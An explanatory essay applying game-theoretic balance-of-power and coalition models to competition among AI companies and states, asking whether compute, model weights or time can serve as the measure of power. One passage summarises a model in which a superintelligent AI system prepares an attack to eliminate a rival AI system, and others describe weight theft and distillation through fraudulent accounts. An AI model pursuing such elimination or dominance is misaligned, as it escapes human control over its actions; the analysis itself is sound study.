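# Measuring the power of AI actors in balance-of-power models

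## Balance-of-power models and the one resource they assume

The balance of power is one of the oldest ideas in the study of international politics. States that fear one another combine against whichever of them grows too strong, and the prospect of this keeps any one of them from conquering the rest. Writers long disagreed about the idea's implications, such as whether equal powers were safer than unequal ones, and even about what the phrase meant. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle 1998) quotes a complaint by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose that scholars could not tell whether the phrase named a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description of international systems, the goals of decision makers or a recipe for peace.

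In the 1980s a few political scientists modeled the balance of power using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Wagner published one such model in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986). Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published another in the same year, added an analysis of preventive war in 1987, and wrote a book on the subject with Gregory Rose in 1989. In all of this work, each state has one number, the amount it holds of some resource (the power resource). These numbers determine which groups of states can beat everyone else, which groups can prevent that, and which states survive.

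A handful of companies and governments compete in artificial intelligence, and people already argue about who is ahead and who could team up against whom. A balance-of-power model of this competition needs a number for each actor's power, so somebody has to decide what the United States, China, OpenAI or Google has 120 units *of*. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, treats AI as an instrument of national power and starts from a need to define, measure and forecast that power.

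Two of the obvious candidates are compute and model weights. Compute is computing capacity for training and running AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for specialised chips together with the software and infrastructure they need. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

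### What the models take for granted

S is the set of actors, numbered from 1 to n, and rᵢ is the amount of the power resource that actor i holds. R is the total, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. A coalition is any group of actors, and its strength is the sum of what its members hold. Adding holdings this way is a large assumption. It treats two allied armies of 50 as exactly as strong as one army of 100, ignoring any strength lost to bad coordination or gained because one member has ships and another has soldiers.

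*Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) assumes that the resource is infinitely divisible, that every state has some and wants more, and that it enables states to overcome their adversaries. In the working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), the resource that states maximise also measures their ability to win a conflict. An actor that takes 10 units from a neighbour therefore becomes richer and stronger by 10, and the neighbour becomes poorer and weaker by the same amount. Actors can also transfer any amount of the resource peacefully.

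In the basic model R stays constant, so one actor's gain is always another's loss. The model also works if all actors grow at the same rate, because only shares matter. If every holding doubles, half of the total doubles too, and the same coalitions win. The model runs into problems when some actors grow faster than others. Niou and Ordeshook dropped the assumption of equal growth when they studied preventive war, in which an actor attacks a rival now because the rival will be too strong later.

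In *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, the second chapter of the 1989 book, the game's only explicit rule is that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. A side with 151 units always beats a side with 149 and takes everything it had. Fighting also uses up no resources. According to the review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), this assumption keeps the model simple and makes no difference to the theoretical results.

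These models assume complete information, which means that every feature of the game, including each actor's holdings, is common knowledge among the players. Wagner distinguishes this from perfect information, which means that each player also knows what moves the others have made so far. The models rely heavily on complete information. If the outcome of a war follows from comparing the two sides' total holdings, and everyone knows those totals, then an actor that would lose has every reason to bargain before it is attacked.

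Each actor wants first to survive and then to get as much of the resource as it can. No actor likes or hates another. Niou and Ordeshook recognized that this is far from real diplomacy, and compared their model to the frictionless planes of an introductory physics course.

### Winning coalitions, blocking coalitions and essential actors

A winning coalition is a group of actors able to overcome everyone outside it. If the larger side wins, this is any coalition holding more than R/2. A winning coalition is minimal if it stops winning when any member leaves.

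Niou and Ordeshook's example has five actors with holdings of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win, and no actor can win alone. Actor 1, the largest, needs one partner, which can be any of the other four. Those four can win without actor 1 only if they all join, because the strongest three hold 140 together. There are therefore five minimal winning coalitions.

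| Minimal winning coalition | Combined holdings | Holdings if its smallest member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Actors 1 and 2 | 170 | 120 |
| Actors 1 and 3 | 170 | 120 |
| Actors 1 and 4 | 160 | 120 |
| Actors 1 and 5 | 160 | 120 |
| Actors 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 180 | 140 |

Eleven other coalitions also win, such as actors 1, 2 and 3 together, but each has at least one member it could lose and still win.

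An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, and inessential otherwise. All five actors in the example are essential. The holdings matter only because they determine the list of minimal winning coalitions. Actors 2 and 4 are in exactly the same position, although one has a quarter more than the other, and the list would not change if the four small actors had 45 units each. An error in estimating holdings from the outside therefore does no harm unless it moves some coalition across the halfway line.

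Whether an actor is essential depends little on its size. Suppose four actors hold 120, 100, 70 and 10 units. Any two of the first three hold more than 150, half the total, and the actor with 10 never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so it is inessential. If three actors instead hold 145, 145 and 10, any two of them win, and the actor with 10 is in two of the three winning pairs, the same number as each of the larger actors.

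The third kind of group, the blocking coalition, is one without which the remaining actors cannot form a winning coalition. Members of a blocking coalition need not be able to beat anybody. They only have to hold so much that the rest cannot reach more than half, and this means that a coalition blocks when it holds R/2 or more. Under the majority rule, then, a coalition that blocks without winning must hold exactly half. No group in the five-actor example adds up to exactly 150, and so every blocking coalition there is also a winning one. (If victory takes more than a bare majority, the gap between winning and blocking widens.)

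### Why every actor must be essential

Van Belle, who tested the theory on people playing a seven-player simulation over the internet, defines the two notions of stability used in these models. System stability means that every state can guarantee its own survival. Resource stability means that every state can also keep the resources it has, so the distribution of power does not change. Resource stability therefore implies system stability, but a system can be stable while its states gain and lose resources indefinitely, as long as none disappears. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, conclude that both kinds are possible.

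Niou and Ordeshook's central theorem concerns the first kind. Every actor survives exactly when every actor is essential.

The actors with 120, 100, 70 and 10 units illustrate half of the theorem. Suppose actors 1 and 2 agree to take actor 4's ten units and share them. Any coalition that would win with actor 4 would also win without it, so nobody needs its support, and the actors that could protect it do better by dividing its units among themselves. Actor 4 also can't stop an attacker by giving it units. An attacker stops wanting more only when it reaches half of the total (for a reason explained below), and even the largest actor is 30 units short of that, while actor 4 has only 10. Once actor 4 is eliminated, the other three are all essential and the eliminations stop.

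The bribe fails for any inessential actor, whatever the numbers. Suppose an actor i has enough resources to lift another actor j from below half of the total to half or above. If i can lift j above half, the two win together and j does not win alone, so i is essential. If i can lift j only to exactly half, the remaining actors hold the other half. They win with i and fall short without it, so i is again essential. An inessential actor therefore never has enough resources to lift another actor to half or above, which is the only transfer that would save it.

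The other half of the theorem takes longer to prove, but its main step is to show that two coalitions overlap. Let i be an essential actor and let some winning coalition threaten it. Since i is essential, it belongs to a minimal winning coalition of its own. Both coalitions hold more than half of the total, so they must share a member, j. This member has to choose between attacking i and siding with i, and i can bid for its support. The bid has value to j because i's coalition loses without i, so j cannot take the winnings and drop i. The attackers can raise their own bid only so far, because none of them will let j hold more than half of R, which would allow it to overcome all the others combined, including its recent partners. The full proof also has to deal with counterbids. Niou and Ordeshook ask whether a threatened actor has a viable counter, which can be either a coalition against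 the attackers or a gift of resources to one of them.

j might promise to help and then not do so. Earlier work on coalitions, above all William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), relied on cooperative game theory, which treats agreements as enforceable. Wagner thought this was Riker's mistake, since no court can enforce agreements between states. His own game is noncooperative: the players move in turn and keep a promise only if it is in their interest. Niou and Ordeshook's 1990 article also recasts their theory without outside enforcement, and they find at least one abstract world in which anarchy yields stability. Wagner even concluded that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make international systems less stable. In his game, victims survive partly because their attackers cannot stop one another from taking too much, and attackers who could bind themselves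 to a fair division would have less to fear from dividing up a victim.

### How a small actor buys its survival

In the earlier example, five actors hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. Actors 1 and 2 threaten to take actor 5's 40 units and split them evenly, which would leave the five with 140, 70, 50, 40 and 0.

Actor 5 responds by giving 30 of its units to actor 1, at once and without a fight. The holdings are now 150, 50, 50, 40 and 10. Actor 1 has more than the attack would have brought it, actor 2 has lost its partner, and actor 5 survives with a quarter of its former holdings.

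The reprieve lasts because actor 1 now holds exactly half of the resources. The other four together also hold 150, so actor 1 cannot win alone and no coalition can win without it. Suppose actor 1 looks for a partner for another attack. If the spoils give actor 1 even one extra unit, it passes 150 and can overcome everyone, including the partner, so no partner agrees. If all the spoils go to the partner, actor 1 gains nothing and has no reason to fight. If it attacks alone, the other four have to defend the victim together, because actor 1 could overcome all of them if it passed 150. No one attacks again, so the system is resource-stable.

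The gift must be exactly 30. A gift of 29 leaves actor 1 at 149, with one unit still to gain from an attack, while a gift of 31 gives it control of the system. The gift of 30 also illustrates the difference between blocking and winning, because actor 1 alone and the other four together are then each a blocking coalition, but neither is a winning one.

To do better, actor 5 could propose that actor 1 join it against actor 2 instead, and offer 30 of actor 2's 50 units to actor 1. But actor 2 can make the same 30-unit gift that actor 5 made, and actor 1 ends up with 150 units in every case. Niou and Ordeshook break the tie by assuming that actors prefer peaceful transfers to gains from war. *Alliances, balance, and stability* notes that it is unclear why actors would have this preference, since war uses up no resources in the model.

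The other four actors can also threaten the large one, actor 1, by agreeing to divide its 120 units equally. They would end up with 80, 80, 70 and 70. Actor 1 can counter without making a gift by proposing a new coalition to actor 2, in which the two attack actors 4 and 5 and actor 2 takes all 80 of their units. The pair is strong enough to do this, and actor 2 would have 130 units instead of 80.

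Wagner's game does not include gifts of resources. Suppose that two actors attack a third. The victim turns its resources against one of them, and the other absorbs what it can without opposition. As the unopposed attacker approaches half of the total resources, the opposed one can see that it will be next, so it has reason to change sides. The victim keeps whatever it has left at that moment, and that amount depends on how fast an attacker can absorb resources compared with how long states need to redirect theirs. Wagner derives from this set-up that constant-sum systems of two, three, four or five actors can all be stable, that three is in a well-defined sense the most stable number, and that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal.

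Niou and another political scientist, Robert Powell, separately told Wagner that a victim with the power to give resources away would lose less by handing the unopposed attacker just enough to reach half. Wagner agreed, provided the transfer is over before the other attacker can respond. If the other attacker has time to make a counter-offer, it and the victim will both prefer to join forces against the one who tries to take the gift. So the rescue in the five-actor example needs a resource that can change hands quickly. A payment between banks meets that condition, but the handover of a data centre might not.

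Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied what happens if the weaker side gives ground gradually. Depending on how sharply resources change the military odds, the weaker state may eventually lose everything, or the two sides may reach a lasting division. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the odds change as sharply as possible, from certain defeat just below half of the total resources to certain victory just above it, and this abrupt change gives the large actor a point at which to stop.

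The gift has little historical support. *Alliances, balance, and stability* compares it to appeasement, and finds no case in which others appeased an aggressor by giving it half of the power in the system. France's surrender in 1940 did not bring Germany close to preponderance, and the surrender of the whole of Western Europe would not have done so either. People who appease an aggressor usually hope to moderate its intentions, and nobody does it to make the aggressor stronger. This is a fair objection to the gift as a description of diplomacy, but it matters less for the definitions, because which coalitions win and which block depends only on the holdings.

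### Companies and states as the actors

The actors in a model about AI could be states, as in *AI Sovereignty*, which begins with the dynamics inside one nation and then adds competition between two or more. They could also be companies. A model can hardly mix the two freely, because the holdings have to add up to R with nothing counted twice. If the United States is an actor and its holdings include the chips in American data centres, then OpenAI cannot also be listed as an owner of some of those chips. A mixed list is possible only if the modeller first decides whether the company or its government would really control the chips when it mattered, and this may be what is in dispute.

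"Overcoming" an adversary also has to be redefined for companies. According to the same review essay, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose tacitly use "resources" to mean "military power potential", so for states the term can keep its original meaning: one side defeats the other, or could do so and therefore gets its way. Companies do not conquer each other, so the nearest equivalents are that one group can outbuild and undersell the others until they give up, can buy them, or can set terms they have to accept.

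Elimination can be applied to AI actors fairly easily if it means losing rank. The 1990 article is about the sovereignty of states, and taken literally, elimination means that a state loses its independence. But when Niou, Ordeshook and Rose applied their theory to Europe before 1914, they counted a state as eliminated when it lost its great-power rank, even if it survived as a country. The same reading suits AI companies rather well. A developer is eliminated when it can no longer train models near the frontier, even if it keeps a profitable business built on another developer's weights. A state is eliminated when it can use advanced AI only on terms that other states set.

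This looser reading somewhat weakens the assumption that the winner takes what the loser had. The assumption holds fairly well when one developer buys another, since the buyer gets the chips, the weights and at least some of the staff. But when a developer merely falls behind, its rented chips and researchers go to whoever rents or hires them next, which may not be the rival that beat it.

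## What a measure of power has to do

A resource has to pass four tests to serve as the measure of power in a balance-of-power model, because the modeller adds holdings together (additivity), moves them from one actor to another (transferability), assumes that everybody knows them (observability), and lets the larger total win every time (decisiveness). A resource can easily pass one test and fail another. People who want a single number for power often ask for a fungible resource, meaning one that is usable for many purposes and exchangeable unit for unit, as money is. The modeller doesn't need a resource with many uses, since overcoming other actors is the only purpose in the model, but the four tests are stricter than fungibility in other ways.

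An invented example shows why each test matters. Company A holds 40 units, B holds 24, and C and D hold 18 each. A coalition needs more than half of the 100 units to win. A wins with any one partner, and B, C and D win together, so all four are essential. A and B threaten to take D's 18 units and split them evenly, which would leave A with 49. D can save itself by first giving A ten units, as the victim did in the five-actor example, which brings A to exactly half the total.

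### Adding holdings together

A resource is additive when a coalition's power equals the sum of its members' holdings. The majority rule depends on additivity. Four companies can form fifteen coalitions, and we can calculate the strength of all fifteen from the four companies' holdings only if the resource is additive.

Additivity can fail through diminishing returns, where twice the resource gives less than twice the power. This doesn't matter if allies merge their holdings and use them as one actor would, because 58 units still beat 42 as long as more of the resource gives more power. It does matter if allies keep their holdings separate. Suppose each company's strength is the square root of its holding, and a coalition's strength is the sum of those roots. The same coalitions win as before, but D's gift of ten units no longer brings A to half of the total strength. The gift adds about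 0.7 to A's strength and takes 1.4 from D's, leaving A with 7.1 against 12.0 for the other three combined. Even if D gave A everything, A would have 7.6 against 9.1 for B and C, so no gift from D is large enough.

Complementary resources, which are each of little use without the other, cause a different problem. Let a coalition's strength be the smaller of its stock of chips and its stock of researchers. A has 40 units of each, B has 24 of each, C has 18 units of researchers and no chips, and D has 18 units of chips and no researchers. C and D each have a strength of 0 alone but 18 together, so no single number describes D's power. If D now gives A ten units of chips, A's strength stays at 40, because it has no researchers to go with them. But the combined strength of the other three falls from 42 to 32, so A can overcome them all, including D, which the same gift saved in the basic model.

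Allies can also lose strength by pooling it, for instance because they duplicate work or cannot use each other's equipment. B, C and D together have 60 units against A's 40, so they can lose less than a third of that and still beat A. If they lose 40 percent, they have only 36 units left, so A needs no partner and the other three are inessential.

The losses from working with allies seem bearable for states at war. According to an essay on OUPblog, coalition partners greatly raise a state's odds of victory, despite complaints about working with allies. That record probably overstates the benefit of coalitions somewhat, since states can pick partners they expect to work well with. It is also weak evidence about companies that compete for the same customers.

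### Ceding and seizing

A resource is transferable if one actor can cede it to another or seize it from another, and the receiver gains what the other actor loses. Actors have a reason to attack when they can seize a victim's resources, and the victim can escape an attack by ceding them.

If nobody can hand the resource over but attackers can still take it by force, D can no longer save itself with a gift and must find allies instead. D is then in much the same position as the victims in Wagner's game, who survive without gifts when one attacker becomes alarmed by the other's gains.

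If attackers cannot take the resource either, they can still destroy it. Without D's 18 units the total is 82, and A's 40 are 49 percent of it, almost the same share that A would have had after taking half of the spoils. C's share rises from 18 to 22 percent although C did nothing. B's rises to 29 percent, but splitting the spoils would have given it 33. So B has less reason to join the attack and some reason to wait for others to carry it out. D has nothing to bargain with, because even if it scrapped everything it owned, A would have 40 units against 42 for B and C combined, still short of half.

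A resource that D can copy causes the opposite problem, because D keeps what it gives away. If D sends A ten units, D still has 18. A now has 50, but the others have 60, so A is still below half and still has something to gain from an attack. Even if D copies everything it owns to A, A has 58 against 60. The gift worked in the basic model because it raised A's total and lowered D's, but a copy only raises A's. D could also send the same units to B and C, so the gift no longer allies D with anyone.

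Copying also changes theft. An attacker who copies D's holdings gains 18 units, but D keeps its own 18 and is no closer to elimination unless the attacker also deletes the originals. Even this arithmetic overstates what copying adds, because it counts every copied unit as new. If two companies hold the same file, their coalition has no more than either had alone, so additivity fails too.

The gift also requires a resource that can be divided into small units. If it came only in blocks of eight, D could bring A to 48, where A would still want more, or to 56, where A would control everything.

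### Knowing who would win

A resource is observable if rivals can estimate one another's holdings well enough to know who would win. The models need observable resources because they assume complete information. How accurate the estimates must be depends on what the actors want to do. Suppose D believes that A holds 40 units when A really holds 43. The same coalitions win in either case. But if D gives A ten units, expecting to bring it to 50 against the others' 50, A ends up with 53 and overcomes everyone. If A really holds 37, the gift leaves it with 47 against 50, and the attacks continue. So an estimate can be accurate enough to identify the winning coalitions but too rough for a rescue. A also has a motive to hide three of its 43 units, because D's mistake would give it control of the system.

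The rule that any player can overcome a weaker adversary requires a decisive resource, meaning that the side with more of it beats the side with less. Many models of conflict instead use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's inputs into a result or into the odds of one. Suppose that a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the units. A and C together then win 58 percent of the time, and no coalition is certain to win or certain to lose. Half of the total is also no longer a threshold. If B helps A to go from 50 units to 51, A's chance of beating everyone else rises by only one percentage point, and B might well accept that for a share of the spoils.

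Size can matter in less regular ways. In a draft on conflict between AI systems, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example from cybersecurity. An attacker and a defender both search the defender's software for flaws. If each can find only one, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. If both can find nearly all of them, the defender will probably have fixed whatever the attacker finds. Which of two evenly matched sides wins thus depends on how much both have invested, so comparing their totals is not enough to predict the winner.

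### Baldwin's case against a general measure

A resource can be decisive in one kind of contest and useless in another. The political scientist David Baldwin long argued against general measures of power for this reason. His *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) begins by defining power as a kind of causation, in which A has power over B if A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. To call something a cause, we have to say what it causes, so to say that A has power, we have to specify whom A influences (the domain) and in what respect (the scope). In a later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin gives the example of Japan, which may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, and North Korea, for which the reverse may be true.

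Baldwin then applies the same requirement to resources. Something is a power resource only because an actor could use it to get somebody to do something. Oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century, because no one had any use for them. An inventory of resources therefore means little until the analyst describes a situation, just as nobody can tell whether an architect has enough material without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

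Baldwin also argues that an asset in one situation can be a liability in another. Nuclear weapons help deter an attack, but a politician who threatened the voters of New Haven with them would lose the race for mayor. They also hinder a country that wants one of its citizens to become secretary-general of the United Nations. Even within military strategy, weapons built for a first strike can weaken deterrence. This premise is a bigger problem for a single measure of power than the others are. A modeller could give a smaller weight to a resource that is less useful in some situations, but no positive weight is right for a resource that does harm.

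The remaining premise concerns money. In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin imagines an economy with 500,000 goods and no money. Each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good, and people would almost inevitably agree to state all prices in one of them. Politics has no such common unit. Soldiers and tanks are as easy to count as pigs and gold, but there is no rate at which everyone would exchange tanks for votes. The owner of an oil field can exchange it for a factory without much trouble, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot trade that ability for leadership of the Third World. Baldwin allows that some political resources are more fungible than others. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats are useful in most situations, but no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is in a market.

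Baldwin concludes that analysts should assume a power resource is specific to a situation, and that anyone who treats it as fungible must show evidence that it works elsewhere. He thought that past analysts had mostly made the mistake of assuming too much fungibility. Ray Cline, a former head of intelligence analysis at the CIA, had published a formula that gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units of power and the United States 35. When strong states failed against weak ones, as the United States did in Vietnam, analysts blamed poor leadership or a lack of will, but they could defend any estimate of power that way, however bad. Baldwin preferred to say that the loser's resources were wrong for that contest, and that it "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker".

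Baldwin's definition also conflicts with the assumption that total power is constant and one actor's gain is therefore another's loss. If Robinson Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, Baldwin writes, each man gains some control over the other's movements. Similarly, a chip supplier and its largest customer could gain power over each other by signing a long-term contract.

### Art's case for the fungibility of force

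Robert Art, another political scientist, defended the opposite view for military force in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). Art regards force as central to international politics. Baldwin also attributes to Art and Kenneth Waltz the claim that power resources become more fungible as a state has more of them. This has some intuitive appeal, because a state with a huge army, unlike one with a small army, can spare some of it for jobs that armies do badly.

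Baldwin replies that fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount, not what an actor can do with a larger amount. Rich people can buy more things than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. The argument continued in *Security Studies* in 1999, with Baldwin's *Force, fungibility, and influence* and Art's reply, *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

Baldwin's objection to the claim that fungibility grows with the amount of power held seems right, and the claim would also be an odd basis for a model that represents power as a single number. If each unit did more in a large stock than in a small one, the ten units that D gives to A would add more to A's power than they took from D's. The transfer would then increase total power, and it could give A more than half of that total.

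Baldwin's argument leaves more room for coalition models than its tone suggests. He thinks balance-of-power theory has been meaningful to the extent that "power" meant military force and the purpose was to win wars, but he objects that theorists leave this assumption unstated. He considers the power index of the Correlates of War Project, which compiles data on wars, more useful than most such indices because researchers developed it for military questions and have mostly used it for them. A modeller who specifies the kind of contest being modelled therefore answers much of his objection.

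Measuring power is hard in AI because several contests are going on at once. Companies compete to train the most capable model and to sell the most services, while governments want an advantage in war and the ability to cut off a rival's supplies. A company with plenty of cash but mediocre researchers could sell many services and still fall behind in training the most capable models. The set of coalitions that can win may therefore differ from one contest to another.

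### How far the frictionless plane carries

Niou and Ordeshook also use their frictionless plane analogy to defend the single resource as a deliberate idealisation. A physicist first leaves friction out to see what gravity does by itself, and adds it back later. This is a good defence of the theorem, because the messiness of the real world doesn't refute a result about a simplified one. The result's usefulness in the real world depends on how much of it still holds when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

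For the four companies, the list of winning coalitions stays the same if allies lose a quarter of their strength by pooling, or if everyone misjudges A's holdings by three units. But the same three-unit error is enough to make the gift fail. An analyst who only wants to know which coalitions could win or block can therefore use a cruder measure than one who wants to use the full theory of who survives.

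Copying, however, changes the basic model's results too much for a correction to repair. When D can only copy its resource, no gift it can make brings A to half, so the mechanism that saved D is gone. Theft also no longer eliminates the victim.

The idealisation was also easier to defend when the actors were states. Territory, population and industry supported armies, a conqueror could take them from the loser, and war was the contest that theorists cared about most. An AI company's assets are more mixed. A chip is a rival resource, meaning that only one user can use it at a time, and its owner can sell it or lose it to confiscation. But the weights of a trained model are a file that an actor can copy, and the idealisation is hardest to defend for resources of this kind.

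### What formal models of AI rivalry count

Some recent work on AI rivalry uses game theory without giving each actor a stock of one resource. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The model starts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

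Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and sudden "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Only a final extension, which includes shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

Economic growth is a payoff the two countries want here, but a balance-of-power model needs a measure of the means they have to win. A country could grow quickly and still be unable to stop a rival. Coalition theory also doesn't apply with only two players, because neither has a third party to recruit.

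Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure power by time. They want to know whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future, so the actors in their model are AI systems, not companies or states. The first system needs time to prepare an attack. The second starts after a lag and then needs time to prepare a defence. The first system wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. If the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the first system almost certainly eliminates the second. If the lag averages 15 and the attack 30, with the same defence time, its chance of doing so falls to about 0.3 percent. Both results assume a modest spread around the averages.

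Computing power, material resources and intelligence affect the outcome in this model only through their effect on the three durations. Comparing the durations settles the result, so time is decisive by construction. Time does less well on observability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say nobody is in a position to give the durations precise values, which is why they work with probabilities.

Time can also be transferred, though in an unusual way. If the leader shares what it knows and shortens a follower's lag by ten days, its lead over that follower shrinks by ten days. With a third actor in the race, the transfer is no longer constant-sum, because the leader keeps its whole lead over the third actor.

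Neither of these works assigns holdings to several actors and determines which coalitions win or block. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people might keep some influence among many AI systems by joining coalitions, as small states do, but their basic model has one attacker and one defender. The model could not be extended to coalitions by adding up their members' times. Two developers that are each 60 days behind the leader would still be 60 days behind after allying, unless pooling their chips and researchers made them faster.

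## Model weights and training data

Model weights and most training data are non-rival resources, because any number of companies can use copies of the same file at once. When a file is copied, the owner keeps everything and the total goes up, as with the copied units in the four-company example. Copying can also change which coalitions win.

### One copy among three actors

Suppose that A's best model is worth 60 units of power, B's 25 and C's 15. A holds more than half of the 100 units, so it can overcome the other two together, and neither of them is essential. C then obtains A's weights. The table compares what would happen if the weights moved from A to C, as a chip would, with what happens when C copies them.

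| | At the start | C takes the weights and A loses them | C copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 75 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 145 |
| Needed to win | more than 50 | more than 50 | more than 72.5 |
| Minimal winning coalitions | A alone | C alone | any two actors |

C has no use for its old model once it has copied A's, so it ends up with 60 units in the last column, not 75. A has what it had before but can no longer win alone. B's share of the total has dropped from 25 to 17 percent, but B is better off because it used to be inessential and now either of the others could win with its help.

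This result depends on adding allies' holdings together, even though A and C now have the same file. If a coalition is instead only as strong as its best model, A and C still beat B, but A and B can only tie with C, and B and C can only tie with A. A and C then form the only minimal winning coalition, either of them can block alone, and B is inessential again.

For similar models, the best-model rule seems more accurate. Developers train rival models on much the same text and for much the same jobs, so the second model mostly has the same strengths as the first. Allies can therefore gain only a little by sending each task to whichever model does it better.

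The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is good for ranking models and measuring the gaps between them, but it has no natural zero, so sums of scores are meaningless. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 of March 2023 a score of 126, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive report from a US think tank, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. Two companies that each held GPT-4 would have 252 points between them, but nobody would expect them to outdo Fable 5 at anything.

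### A copy without chips

Model weights have to be loaded onto chips before anyone can use them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can run Kimi K2.6, an open model whose weights take up about 500 gigabytes. With requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 (a token is a word or part of one), a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. An owner with 1,000 racks would therefore get about 400 million tokens per second, while a rival with the same weights and 50 racks would get about 20 million. With a twentieth of the compute, the rival could run about a twentieth as many instances of the model.

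The proportion is only rough. An actor without enough memory to hold the weights cannot run the model at all. An actor whose racks serve fewer users than they could also gets less than its share, because a rack has to read the weights from memory at every step, however many users it is serving.

The number of instances also matters more in some contests than in others. A company that wants to serve a hundred million customers, or to use AI agents for its own research, needs many instances. Someone who wants to find one flaw in a rival's software might need only a few, and for that purpose the small actor's copy is nearly as useful as the original.

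The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had the weights of its own model, Kimi K3, one of the strongest in the world, but lacked the compute to run enough copies. It unveiled the model on July 17, 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because, as Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

### Weights that anyone can download

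Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this "unlocks" the computing capacity that other companies have built, since they can host the model themselves. Publishing the weights helps Moonshot spread its technology but adds less to its holdings in a balance-of-power model, because other companies own the chips that run the copies and can decide what they do.

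An open release changes the actors' relative positions. Suppose somebody publishes a model worth 50 units before C has copied anything. A stays at 60, while B and C download the open model and move up to 50. A's lead over B shrinks from 35 units to 10, and the weights that B and C trained no longer add to their power. If the open model is worth 60, all three actors have weights of equal value. They then differ in how many copies they can run, so compute matters more than it did before the release.

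In comparisons, a company's weights therefore count only for their lead over the best open model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Newer figures are in the same range. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's next open model took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American one, though it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a different index.

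Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025) expect national security agencies to press developers not to release weights once open models become dangerous enough. The gap between open and closed models would then grow.

### Licences, interfaces and theft

An open release of a model's weights gives others the whole trained model, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer can still keep its training data and methods private, so the release does not give others the means to make the next model.

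A developer can also attach conditions to the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military uses, and Abecassis and colleagues warn states not to base their defence planning on models they could lose the legal right to use. This is a good reason for caution in peacetime, but revoking a licence doesn't delete the file, and a state at war could keep running the model. A company that ignored a licence would risk being sued and losing customers. Weights released under the same licence may therefore give more power to a state than to a company.

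Access through an interface is much weaker than holding the weights, because the customer can only send requests to the developer's servers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both worldwide and called the order disproportionate. *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports the company's statement that it had not received specific details of the security concern. A customer abroad could have lost all use of a frontier model from one day to the next. A modeller should probably credit interface access to whoever can switch it off, which in this case arguably included the government as well as the company.

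Someone who stole a model's weights would get everything in the file, without conditions. How much the theft is worth to the thief depends on how good the freely available models are. If the best open model trails the best closed one by four months, stealing the closed model puts the thief about four months ahead of anyone using the open one. The lead runs out unless the thief steals again or trains a successor, but it can still matter a great deal if a contest is decided in those months.

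### Distillation as a partial copy

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. The teacher's owner keeps the weights and may collect its normal fee for the answers, but its lead over the developer shrinks.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. SCSP reports that Anthropic later accused operators with ties to Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026.

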